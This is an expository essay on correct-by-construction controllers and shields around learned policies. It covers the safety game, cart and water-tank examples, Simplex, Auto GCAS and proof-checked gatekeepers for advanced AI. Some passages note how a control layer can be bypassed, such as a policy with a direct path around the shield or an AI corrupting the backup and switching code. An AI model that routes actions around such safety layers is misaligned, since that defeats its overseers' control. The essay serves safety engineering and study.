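# Correct-by-construction controllers as a safety layer for capable AI: prospects and limits

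## What a correct-by-construction controller is and how it is computed

A correct-by-construction controller is a control program computed by an algorithm rather than written and then tested by an engineer. The algorithm takes a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable and a mathematical model of how the surroundings respond to the controller's actions. It returns a controller that provably satisfies the statement in that model. Control engineers developed the method for factories and communication networks, and computer scientists, working largely separately, developed it for programs and digital circuits.

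Since the late 2010s, researchers have also put such controllers around machine-learning systems. A neural network may learn to fly a drone very well, but that doesn't guarantee it will never hit a building. A computed controller between the network and the motors can block or replace an action that would lead to a collision, and nobody has to understand the network for this to work. This makes the idea interesting for very capable AI, whose inner workings nobody understands well either. Researchers disagree about how widely the approach applies. Some defend it for domains that engineers can already model, such as collision avoidance. Others want something more ambitious, a gatekeeper that lets an advanced AI system act only with a checked proof that the risk stays below some bound. Sceptics doubt both, arguing that the worst harms from AI may not fit any specification or model that people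 know how to write.

### The parts and their names

A learned policy is a trained system, such as a neural network, that chooses actions from what it observes. Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually settles on behaviour that earns a high total. In some settings, the errors it makes while learning can be harmful. Even after training, a policy that acts on the best of what it has learned may choose an unsafe action, as Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

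A specification is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable, and an environment model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates both with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. In the model, water leaves the tank at between 0 and 1 litre per second and enters at between 1 and 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. The specification requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that the valve stay in each position for at least three seconds after switching, to limit wear. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the first two requirements are written G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), where G means "at every step".

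All of these are safety properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a delivery drone reaches its destination. No finite stretch of a run can violate this requirement, because the drone may still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is violated once 30 minutes pass without an arrival, whatever the drone does afterward.

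A shield is a correct-by-construction controller that lets a learned policy act freely except where an action would be unsafe. Shields mostly enforce safety properties, because an algorithm can find the last moment at which a correction still prevents a violation. A liveness property, such as the requirement that a drone eventually get home, may have no such moment, so a shield that takes over to enforce it may do so too early, when the policy would have succeeded unaided. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can instead keep the drone out of states from which it can no longer get home, such as having a flat battery halfway. This is enough only under further assumptions about the policy, for example that it keeps exploring every action the shield allows.

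A controller can be checked by verification or computed by synthesis. In verification, a programmer writes a program, states the properties it should have, and then checks whether it has them. In synthesis, the properties come first and a tool generates a program that satisfies them (Tripakis, 2019, *Controller and Program Synthesis*). *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced shields, describes a weakness of each method. Verification has to analyse the design itself, so it fails on designs that are too complex or whose source code a supplier keeps secret. Synthesising a whole system requires a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the system is to build. A shield avoids both problems because the algorithm that synthesises it never analyses the design and needs only the few properties that matter most.

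### The safety game

The algorithm treats control as a safety game between two players, in which the controller tries to avoid bad states whatever the environment does. Treating the environment, such as wind or water, as a player makes the algorithm account for every case that the model allows, including the worst one.

In a routine first step, a tool translates each safety property into a small automaton with an error state and runs it alongside the environment model. The tool marks a combined state of the two as bad if the automaton has reached its error state. A rule such as "keep the valve setting for three seconds" requires memory, so the automaton counts the seconds in its own state. After this step, every safety property is a requirement never to enter a bad state.

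The algorithm then works backwards from disaster.

1. Start with the set of bad states.
2. Add every state from which the environment can force the game into the set in one step. These are the states where each action open to the controller has at least one environment response that leads into the set.
3. Repeat the second step, with the enlarged set, until a full pass adds nothing.

Let B₀ be the set of bad states. Then Bₙ₊₁ is Bₙ plus every state s such that for every action a there is a response e with next(s, a, e) in Bₙ. With finitely many states, the set must eventually stop growing, and the procedure ends. The states outside the final set form the winning region, from which the controller can avoid bad states forever.

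The guarantee depends on the states outside the final set being safe. The algorithm did not add these states because each has at least one action after which no environment response leads into the set. If the controller takes that action, the next state is also outside the set, so the controller can choose such an action again at every later step and avoid bad states forever. Conversely, if a state joined the set in round n, the environment can force a bad state within n steps whatever the controller does. The division is therefore exact for the given model, since no controller can guarantee safety from a state in the set.

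Koenighofer and colleagues run the procedure on a drone that flies over a grid of city blocks in a southwest wind. They mark a cell beside a building as dangerous because the wind can carry the drone into the building whether it heads north or east. They then mark cells one step further out as dangerous if the wind can push the drone from them into the first group, and so on outwards. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph of states and moves, but that graph can be enormous for realistic systems.

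### A cart and a wall

A smaller example is a cart rolling towards a wall. Its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and its distance d from the wall is measured in whole units. At each step the controller brakes, holds or accelerates, changing the speed by at most 1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. If d falls below 0, the cart has crashed. Each action has exactly one outcome, so the environment player has no choices to make and the arithmetic is short.

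The bad states are those with d below 0. In the first round, the algorithm adds the states where even braking causes a crash in the next step. At speed 1, braking stops the cart without moving it further, so the algorithm adds no states. At speed 2, the cart still moves 1 unit while braking, so it adds d = 0. At speed 3, the cart moves 2 units, so it adds d = 0 and d = 1.

The second round adds a single state to the set, speed 3 at d = 2. Holding speed there crashes at once, and braking brings the cart to d = 0 at speed 2, a state the first round added. In the third round, the nearest candidate is speed 3 at d = 3. It stays out of the set because braking from it leads to d = 1 at speed 2, then to d = 0 at speed 1, then to a standstill. No state qualifies in this round, so the algorithm stops.

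So speeds 1, 2 and 3 are safe only if d is at least 0, 1 and 3, respectively. These values match the cart's shortest stopping distances, since a cart at speed v that brakes as hard as it can covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 units before it stops.

The shield allows an action if the resulting state lies in the winning region. Choosing a new speed w uses w units of track and must leave at least w(w − 1)/2, so d must be at least w(w + 1)/2. This minimum is 0, 1, 3 and 6 for new speeds 0 to 3. At speed 2, the shield therefore allows braking when d is at least 1, holding speed when d is at least 3, and accelerating when d is at least 6.

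| Speed now | Safe if | Brake allowed if | Hold allowed if | Accelerate allowed if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d ≥ 0 | (already at rest) | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 1 |
| 1 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 3 |
| 2 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 3 | d ≥ 6 |
| 3 | d ≥ 3 | d ≥ 3 | d ≥ 6 | (already at top speed) |

A cruder safeguard would look one step ahead and block only actions that crash the cart immediately. At speed 2 with d = 5, it would let the cart accelerate, because the cart would still be 2 units short of the wall after that step. But the cart would then be moving at speed 3, and no action could prevent a crash. Even full braking would take it to d = 0 at speed 2, and the next step would put it through the wall. The backward computation finds this in advance, so the shield blocks the acceleration.

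Suppose a reckless policy always requests the highest available speed, and the cart starts from rest at d = 10. The shield does not intervene in the first three steps, as the cart accelerates to speed 3 and moves to d = 9, then 7, then 4. The policy then requests to hold speed 3, but the shield permits only braking, and the cart moves to d = 2 at speed 2. Again the shield permits only braking, which brings the cart to d = 1 at speed 1. The shield now blocks acceleration but lets the cart hold its speed, so it reaches d = 0. On the next step the shield makes it brake, and it comes to rest against the wall without crashing.

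In the water tank example, the shield must allow for an environment with real choices. Once the policy opens the inlet valve, the valve must stay open for three seconds. Inflow may be as high as 2 litres per second and outflow may be zero, so the level may rise by 6 litres before the valve can close. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute therefore blocks opening above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing the valve means three seconds without inflow, during which the tank may lose 3 litres. The combined game for this tank has 602 states. A person could have worked out both thresholds by hand, but that becomes unrealistic with several interacting rules. The algorithm is no harder to trust when there are more rules.

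### Before the policy or after it

A shield can act before or after the policy selects an action. In the first arrangement, the shield sends the policy a list of allowed actions at each step, and the policy selects one. With the cart at speed 2 and d = 4, the list contains braking and holding. In the second arrangement, the shield receives the selected action and passes it on if the resulting state lies in the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that keeps the cart in that region. If the policy selects acceleration at d = 4, the shield sends the motors a command to hold or brake, depending on how the designer set up the substitution.

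Both versions enforce the same specification, so the choice between them is practical. A shield before the policy leaves the final decision to the policy, but the policy must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several standard learning algorithms have variants that can. A shield after the policy works with any policy, including one that has already finished training and has no information about the shield. During training, however, if the shield swaps one action for another, the learner may credit the reward to the wrong action. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one, so the substitute stays close to the policy's preference.

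They consider giving the learner either a penalty for an action that the shield overrules or the reward that the substitute action earned. A penalty gives the learner some reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If it receives the substitute's reward instead, it never has to stop, since it isn't penalized for proposing them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because a policy that behaved perfectly behind it may have learned nothing about safety.

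A shield's permissiveness is how much of the policy's safe behaviour it leaves untouched. This matters because safety alone is easy to achieve: a shield that never let the cart move would satisfy the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, the action would create a real chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. A shield that allowed more would depend on the true environment being less dangerous.

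### Why a clever policy does not matter, and what does

The safety argument does not depend on how the policy picks its actions. The system starts in the winning region, which contains no bad state, and every executed action keeps it there, whatever the environment does. This holds whether the policy acts at random, plans brilliantly or is written to crash the cart. A better planner might run the cart closer to the wall more of the time, but the cart would still be in the winning region.

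Bloem and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants to certify a complex design against a few critical requirements can certify the shield, or the procedure that computed it, instead of the design. The certificate also remains valid when the design is replaced, which is a considerable advantage for learned policies because developers retrain them often.

The theorem's guarantee holds only if its premises are true, so if a shielded system violates its specification, at least one premise was false.

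The environment model must include everything the real environment can do, though it may include more. If a pipe can deliver 2 litres per second into a tank, a model that allows 3 would produce a shield that is safe but more cautious than necessary, while a model that caps the inflow at 1 would produce a shield that lets the tank overflow. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won for the controller once the observed behaviour contradicts the model, and the shield may do anything from then on, because the algorithm guarantees correct play only in environments that conform to the model.

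The shield must also observe the state correctly and in time to act on it. The cart's shield, for example, needs exact readings of speed and distance. A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state labelled "collision", but Koenighofer and colleagues point out that it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. When the state is partly hidden, researchers can compute a shield that allows only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. Such shields are more restrictive, and computing policies for models with partly hidden states is in general hard or even undecidable.

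Every action that can affect whether the specification holds has to pass through the shield. This is an assumption about wiring, permissions and software, and the game solver does not check it. The diagrams make it look trivial because they show only one arrow from policy to shield and another from shield to environment. If the cart's policy had a second cable to the motor, it could bypass the shield, and the proof would no longer apply.

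The system also has to start inside the winning region, and designers usually add a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case it ends up outside. A winning region may not exist, because for some specifications no controller can succeed against every behaviour the model allows. Designers then have to weaken the specification or accept a small stated probability of failure.

### Two lineages

The oldest part of this theory that closely resembles a shield is supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded within control engineering in the 1980s. It deals with systems that change through discrete events, such as a part arriving, a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, their 1989 survey, divides events into controllable ones, which a controller can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. Starting a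 machine is typically controllable, while its breakdown is not. A supervisor, the equivalent of a shield, observes the events so far and decides which controllable events to disable next so that the system stays within a specification.

A specification is achievable in this framework only if any event sequence it permits is still permitted after adding any uncontrollable event that can physically follow. The safety game uses the same idea, with the environment's moves in place of uncontrollable events. When a specification fails this test, it has a unique largest part that passes, and Ramadge and Wonham give a procedure that computes this part by repeated trimming. The resulting supervisor is the least restrictive one possible.

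Their best-known example has a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and admits only one of the animals, and the controller can shut any door except one. The animals must never share a room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The procedure starts from a joint model with 25 states and yields a supervisor with two. While both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. Once the cat leaves, the supervisor keeps the mouse in its room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. Once the mouse leaves, the supervisor keeps the cat in its room and lets the mouse visit only the rooms from which it can get back.

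The requirement that the animals can always return is an instance of nonblocking, which means that from every state the supervised system can reach, some path leads to the completion of a task. The plain safety game has no counterpart to this requirement. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, show why the theory needs it. Without it, a supervisor could disable every event it is able to, which is as safe as any supervisor can be but may leave the system stuck. Nonblocking is weaker than liveness, though, because it guarantees only that a path to completion exists. The supervisor cannot make the system take that path, since it can disable events but not force them. In this respect it resembles a shield placed before the policy, whereas a shield placed after the policy issues an action of its own.

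*Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) still uses this definition. It describes a synthesized supervisor as correct-by-construction and lists its objectives as safety, controllability (the supervisor restricts only controllable events) and nonblockingness.

Computer science reached similar mathematics from a different question. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether a machine could turn a logical specification directly into a working system, and mathematicians answered in principle around 1970. Early practical methods extracted a program from a proof that the specification was satisfiable. Ehlers and colleagues explain that this is not enough for a reactive system, which keeps exchanging inputs and outputs with its surroundings. Satisfiability shows only that the specification can be met for some behaviour of the environment, but a correct system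 must meet it for every behaviour. In the late 1980s Amir Pnueli, Roni Rosner and others recast the problem as a game against the environment, and the field became known as reactive synthesis. It handles liveness as well as safety, but it generally has no equivalent of the unique least restrictive supervisor, which exists in the basic supervisory framework whenever any supervisor does. For example, a controller that must eventually act may wait any finite number of steps, but one that permitted every finite wait would also permit waiting for ever.

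In 2015, Bloem and colleagues used reactive synthesis to build a safety layer called a shield. They worked on hardware, and their main example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller can be arbitrarily complex, with sensors, timers and optimised traffic flow. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without an all-red phase between. Keeping both lights red permanently would satisfy all three, so they also require the shield to interfere as little as possible. It may deviate from the controller only once a violation has become unavoidable, and then for at most k steps in a row. If the controller errs again during those k steps, the shield keeps enforcing the rules but is no longer required to stay close to the controller's output.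 For the traffic light, their tool found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second, and the circuit needed 41 logic gates.

A traffic-light shield can treat its inputs as arbitrary because it sets the lights directly. A shield for a car also needs a model of motion to connect braking now with staying off a cliff later. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning by adding a coarse model of the environment. They also showed that learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary environment still converge behind a shield, because a fixed shield and its environment together form just another environment.

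The 2018 conference version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* reports tests on robots in grid mazes, a simulated car that circles a block, the water tank and a game modelled on Pac-Man. Computing each shield took less than seven seconds on a desktop computer. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one and learned faster. The shielded Pac-Man cleared its maze from the first episode. The worlds were tiny, and for the grid mazes the shield had an exact model of the environment, so the absence of violations there confirms the theorem more than it tests whether its premises hold in practice. The paper names the need for a model as the main downside of the approach, but argues that it is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, no method can tell which actions are safe without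 some account of how that environment behaves.

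## The case for shields where the environment is well understood

People who build shields observe that keeping a machine safe usually takes less knowledge than making it perform well. A delivery drone's best route depends on the address, the weather, the battery and the day's other deliveries, but whether its next move could hit a wall depends only on where it is, where the walls are and how the wind can push it. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore model only the features of the environment that affect safety, leaving out, for example, temperature and the drone's destination. On a grid of 400 cells, a model that tracks both the drone and its destination has 400 × 400 = 160,000 states, while one that tracks only the drone has 400. An algorithm can therefore compute a shield in some domains where computing the best policy is infeasible.

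Aerospace engineers call the same approach run time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that, as with any shield, the proof does not depend on the main controller, which may even be a human. This independence matters in fields such as commercial aviation, where engineers may disregard a dangerous failure only if it happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues see a safety layer as a near-term route to certifying systems that contain neural networks, which are often too complex for rigorous guarantees themselves.

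### A simple controller behind a complex one

Many of these layers follow the Simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple verified backup controller and a rule for choosing which one acts. The computer scientist Lui Sha describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates how a shield works with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting routine correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They run the fast routine inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast routine gives a wrong answer or runs past a deadline, the slow routine sorts the list instead. The output is therefore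 correct whatever the fast routine does, and Sha notes that the argument would still hold if a person did the sorting.

Physical control is harder, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct. The Simplex switching rule instead checks whether the backup controller could still stabilise the system after the command. If it could, the rule accepts the command, even a poor one. It rejects any command that might lead to a state from which the backup controller could not stabilise the system.

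Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. Boeing developed the normal controller specially for the 777 to give optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which were more than 25 years old when Sha wrote and which engineers understood well. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Sha trusts the secondary controller because it is simple and has been in service for a long time, although it was not synthesized from a specification.

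Engineers using the architecture must still verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup controller or the switching code, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the designers assumed possible. Protecting the backup and the switching code from corruption would be much harder with an AI system that can write and run code than with a flight computer.

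### Checking an escape plan before every action

Classic Simplex requires engineers to verify the backup controller in advance for every state in which it might have to take over. This excludes many controllers that work well but are hard to verify, including neural networks. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021; CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery) introduced Black-box Simplex, a variant that replaces the advance proof with a check during operation. Before the system carries out an action, a decision module checks that the backup controller has a way to recover afterwards.

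The module always keeps one escape plan in store. This is a finite sequence of commands that, according to the environment model, keeps the system safe from its current state and ends somewhere it can remain safe indefinitely, such as at a standstill. At each step, the module does the following:

1. It receives an action from the untrusted controller and predicts the state that would follow.
2. It asks the backup controller for an escape plan from that predicted state.
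3. It simulates the action followed by the plan. If the whole run is safe and ends in a permanently safe state, the module executes the action and stores the new plan.
4. Otherwise, it discards both and executes the next command of the plan already in store.

The safety proof uses induction to show that, at every step, the current state is safe and the stored plan works from it. Designers make this claim true at the start, for instance by starting a vehicle at rest with the plan "stay at rest". Suppose the claim is true at some step. If the module accepts a new action, it has checked that the next state is safe and that the new plan works from there. If it rejects the action, it follows the stored plan for one step, and the rest of that plan works from the next state. If the stored plan has no commands left, the system has reached its permanently safe state and stays there. In each case the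 claim is true at the next step, so it is true at every later step.

The cart from the previous section illustrates the procedure. At distance 7 from the wall and speed 2, the reckless policy selects acceleration, which would bring the cart to distance 4 at speed 3. The backup controller computes a plan to brake three times from there, which would stop the cart at distance 1, so the module accepts the acceleration and stores the plan. The policy then selects holding speed 3. That would put the cart at distance 1, where it would hit the wall on the following step even under full braking. The module rejects the action and applies the first of the three stored braking moves instead.

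Now suppose the backup controller has a bug and, when the policy first selects acceleration, plans to hold speed 3 afterwards instead of braking. The simulation of this plan ends in a crash, so the module rejects the acceleration and uses the plan from the previous step, which slows the cart to speed 1 at distance 6. The bug delays the cart but doesn't make it unsafe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* applies the method to simulated groups of robots and of F-16 aircraft, and some of the controllers are neural networks. The aircraft avoid collisions even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

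The model, the simulation code and the definition of a permanently safe state all have to be trustworthy, but neither controller does. If the environment can respond in several ways, the simulation also has to cover them all. Nobody has to solve the safety game in advance, because the module examines only one possible future at a time. However, the method can be less permissive than the full shield. For the cart, the two allow exactly the same actions, because braking is always the best escape. But if an aircraft's only escape plan is to climb, the method would have to reject a path that the aircraft could leave safely by turning. Hobbs and colleagues point out more generally that the size and shape of the set of safe states depend on which controller has to keep the system inside it.

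### What shields do to learning

In small simulated worlds, adding a safety layer has often improved performance. Koenighofer and colleagues trained drones to deliver packages on a grid with the same standard learning algorithm, both with and without a shield placed before the policy.

In the first demonstration, a second drone shares the airspace. The shield models it as an adversary trying to collide, so the guarantee holds however the second drone flies. The learner earns a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded learner eventually avoided most collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded learner never collided, during training or afterwards, and reached that level of reward in a fraction of the time. It learned faster because the shield already prevented collisions,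 and avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task.

The second demonstration replaces the adversary with wind, which has a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step, in a direction that varies from cell to cell. A shield that forbids all risk must treat every possible gust as if it were certain. Koenighofer and colleagues compared it with probabilistic shields, which tolerate a small stated risk. To compute one, let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of a crash within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a crash, and x(s, 0) is 0 for every other state. The risk of an action a is then

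risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. For a state that is not a crash, x(s, h) is the smallest of these risks over the available actions. The algorithm fills in the values for one step, then two, and so on up to the chosen horizon. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. In the experiment, the horizon was 20 steps and ε was 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

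| Shield | Route the drone learned | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Slower than with ε = 0.03 or 0.05, and lower reward |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, with slightly more clearance | Fastest learning and highest reward |
| ε = 0 | All the way around the building | Fewest violations, but lower final reward than with some risk allowed |

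Allowing a little risk gave faster learning and a higher reward than allowing none or having no shield. This may be because some routes are much less risky than others. If a single gust can blow the drone into a wall, the risk is 5%. If a crash takes two gusts in a row, the risk is 0.05² = 0.25%. A threshold of zero forbids both routes, while a threshold of 3% forbids only the first.

However, the threshold does not cap the risk of a whole flight. The shield calculates the risk of each step separately, as if the drone would act as safely as possible from then on. A policy that took a 5% risk at each of 20 steps would crash with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if every action passed the test. Koenighofer and colleagues describe this weakness, but they chose the design because the main alternative, a shield that counts risks already taken, is harder to compute and blocks actions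 over dangers the system has already survived.

Two of the same researchers have since tried to make such experiments routine. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note that shields are rarely used in machine learning, even though the theory is well established. They attribute this to a lack of software and the expertise needed to write formal models. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a model and attaches it to standard training code. A companion set of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery floors and hostile agents to the popular MiniGrid collection and automatically generates a formal model of each world.

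They tested the tools in two of these worlds, again averaging over five runs. In the first, the learner crosses slippery tiles beside lava, with a fixed 0.1 probability of slipping in the direction a tile tilts. With a shield threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, it earned high reward early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so its reward was a poor measure of its safety. In the second world, the learner has to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. With a shield threshold of zero, it soon managed both, whereas the unshielded learner never found an effective way to avoid capture.

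These results are good evidence that a shield need not slow learning, but all of them come from small grids. In MiniGridSafe, the world and its model also match by construction, which is the most favourable condition for a shield. The tools still list every state of the model, which Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge limits the tools to small state spaces. Koenighofer and colleagues add that shields can sometimes harm learning, because a learner that never meets an unsafe state may learn less about its task, and a strict shield may keep it from finding the best policy.

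### Fighter aircraft

The best evidence from real use comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a safety layer around human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident at the start of their tutorial, class Auto GCAS as a Simplex design that relies on a backup manoeuvre instead of a precomputed set of safe states.

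The ground collision avoidance system locates the aircraft by GPS, compares its projected path with a digital terrain map and takes over at the last moment when a recovery will still work. The US Air Force put it on F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. By AFRL's figures, collisions with the ground account for about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these fatal accidents, though that is a developer's estimate.

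By December 2026, Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, or about one aircraft a year. The count comes from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who was announcing that Israel's F-16s would also get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy is also adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

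Counting rescues takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. For the F-22, which has a different version of the system, Lockheed Martin confirms one save and the Air Force Safety Center counts three, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Even on a cautious count, a layer that overrides its operator has prevented deaths over more than a decade of service.

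It is less clear how far this supports correct-by-construction controllers, because Auto GCAS did not come out of a synthesis algorithm and the main public evidence for it is testing. Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's trials, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative of real emergencies, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 560. That is impressive for a system that acts only when a crash is otherwise likely, but testing on this scale could not establish a rate of one in a billion. The record therefore supports the architecture, in which a simple backup takes over at the last moment, more than it supports synthesis. The pilots it saved had also lost consciousness, lost their bearings or lost track of the ground, and none of them was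 looking for a way around the system.

### Locks, bridges and cars

Synthesis itself has gone furthest towards practical use in infrastructure. In the Netherlands, researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have worked with Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for roads and waterways, to compute supervisors for navigation locks, movable bridges and road tunnels. Supervisory control theory suits these installations because their events, such as a gate closing or a barrier coming down, are discrete and their rules are easy to state. For example, the gates at one end of a lock may open only while those at the other end are shut. The supervisor satisfies such rules by construction, so engineers can focus their tests on whether the rules and the model are right. There is no count of rescues, as there is for the F-16, because the supervisor disables a dangerous command before an emergency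 can begin.

Automated driving relies more on verification during operation. The safety layer is usually a hand-designed check that runs on each manoeuvre the motion planner proposes, before the car carries it out, so the proof covers the planned movement rather than the planner. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists what existing methods check: the risk of a future collision, the space that other road users could come to occupy, the edges of the road and whether a fallback manoeuvre remains available. A planner that passes the last check always has a fallback, much as in black-box Simplex.

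Shields around learned policies are at an earlier stage. Koenighofer and colleagues write that researchers tried them mainly on computer games for years and have only recently taken first steps in robotics and autonomous driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that the driving filters concentrate on the safety of the vehicle and not on whether it can still complete its task. A command could pass every collision check and still send the car on a detour that uses up the energy it needs to reach its next checkpoint. The paper proposes a further filter that tests whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable, given its checkpoints, forbidden areas and remaining budget.

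### Limits that the builders state

The builders of these systems say the main controller still matters. Hobbs and colleagues write that run time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in a controller but cannot replace that confidence, and that in some situations it is the wrong tool. Operators may also come to depend on the safety layer. In AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, a member of the F-35 test programme warned that a pilot "cannot use Auto GCAS as a crutch" and should fly as if it were not there. A policy trained behind a shield may already depend on the shield as a pilot might depend on Auto GCAS.

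The caveat that Koenighofer and colleagues raise about vision systems applies here too, since no safety layer can correct a wrong description of its surroundings. Auto GCAS largely avoids this problem because mountains don't move, so engineers can map them in advance. AFRL has extended the system to prevent collisions with other aircraft, whose positions can't be mapped in advance, and demonstrated the avoidance algorithms in flight tests in 2017. Some years later, the laboratory reported that the extended system was still not in service because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

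## The case for proof-checked gatekeepers around very capable AI

Auto GCAS relies on a terrain map and a model of how an aircraft climbs, and engineers can make both in advance. No engineer has a comparable model for an AI system that plans research, designs drugs or writes software for other machines to run. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI think such a system could still come with a proof of safety. Other AI systems would do most of the work of writing the model and finding the proof. People would audit the model and rely on a small program to check the proof.

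*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave a shared name to a group of research plans that had developed separately. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, several of the 17 realised how much their plans had in common. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that an AI system is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do, and that tests alone cannot show this.

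### What counts as a guarantee

The proposal adds three components to the AI itself. A world model, their term for an environment model, describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the AI satisfies the specification in that model, ideally with a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but cheap to check and whose existence implies that a property holds. A guaranteed safe AI system is then one whose quantitative guarantee meets three conditions:

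1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability or an asymptotic guarantee, which holds only in the limit of unlimited computation.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the AI and its environment that bears on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

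Shields depend on the same kind of over-approximation, but their designers compute the safe actions themselves. A gatekeeper can instead accept any system, or any single output, that comes with a valid proof.

One of the paper's examples is translating old C programs into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to have none of the security flaws on a stated list. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and nobody needs to know how the model produced it.

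People are harder to model than programs. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, because such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, as the safety game does with the wind. The larger the set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve.

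The strength of the result depends on the quality of each component. The paper grades specifications from 0 to 7 and world models from 0 to 5:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
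| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-written, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

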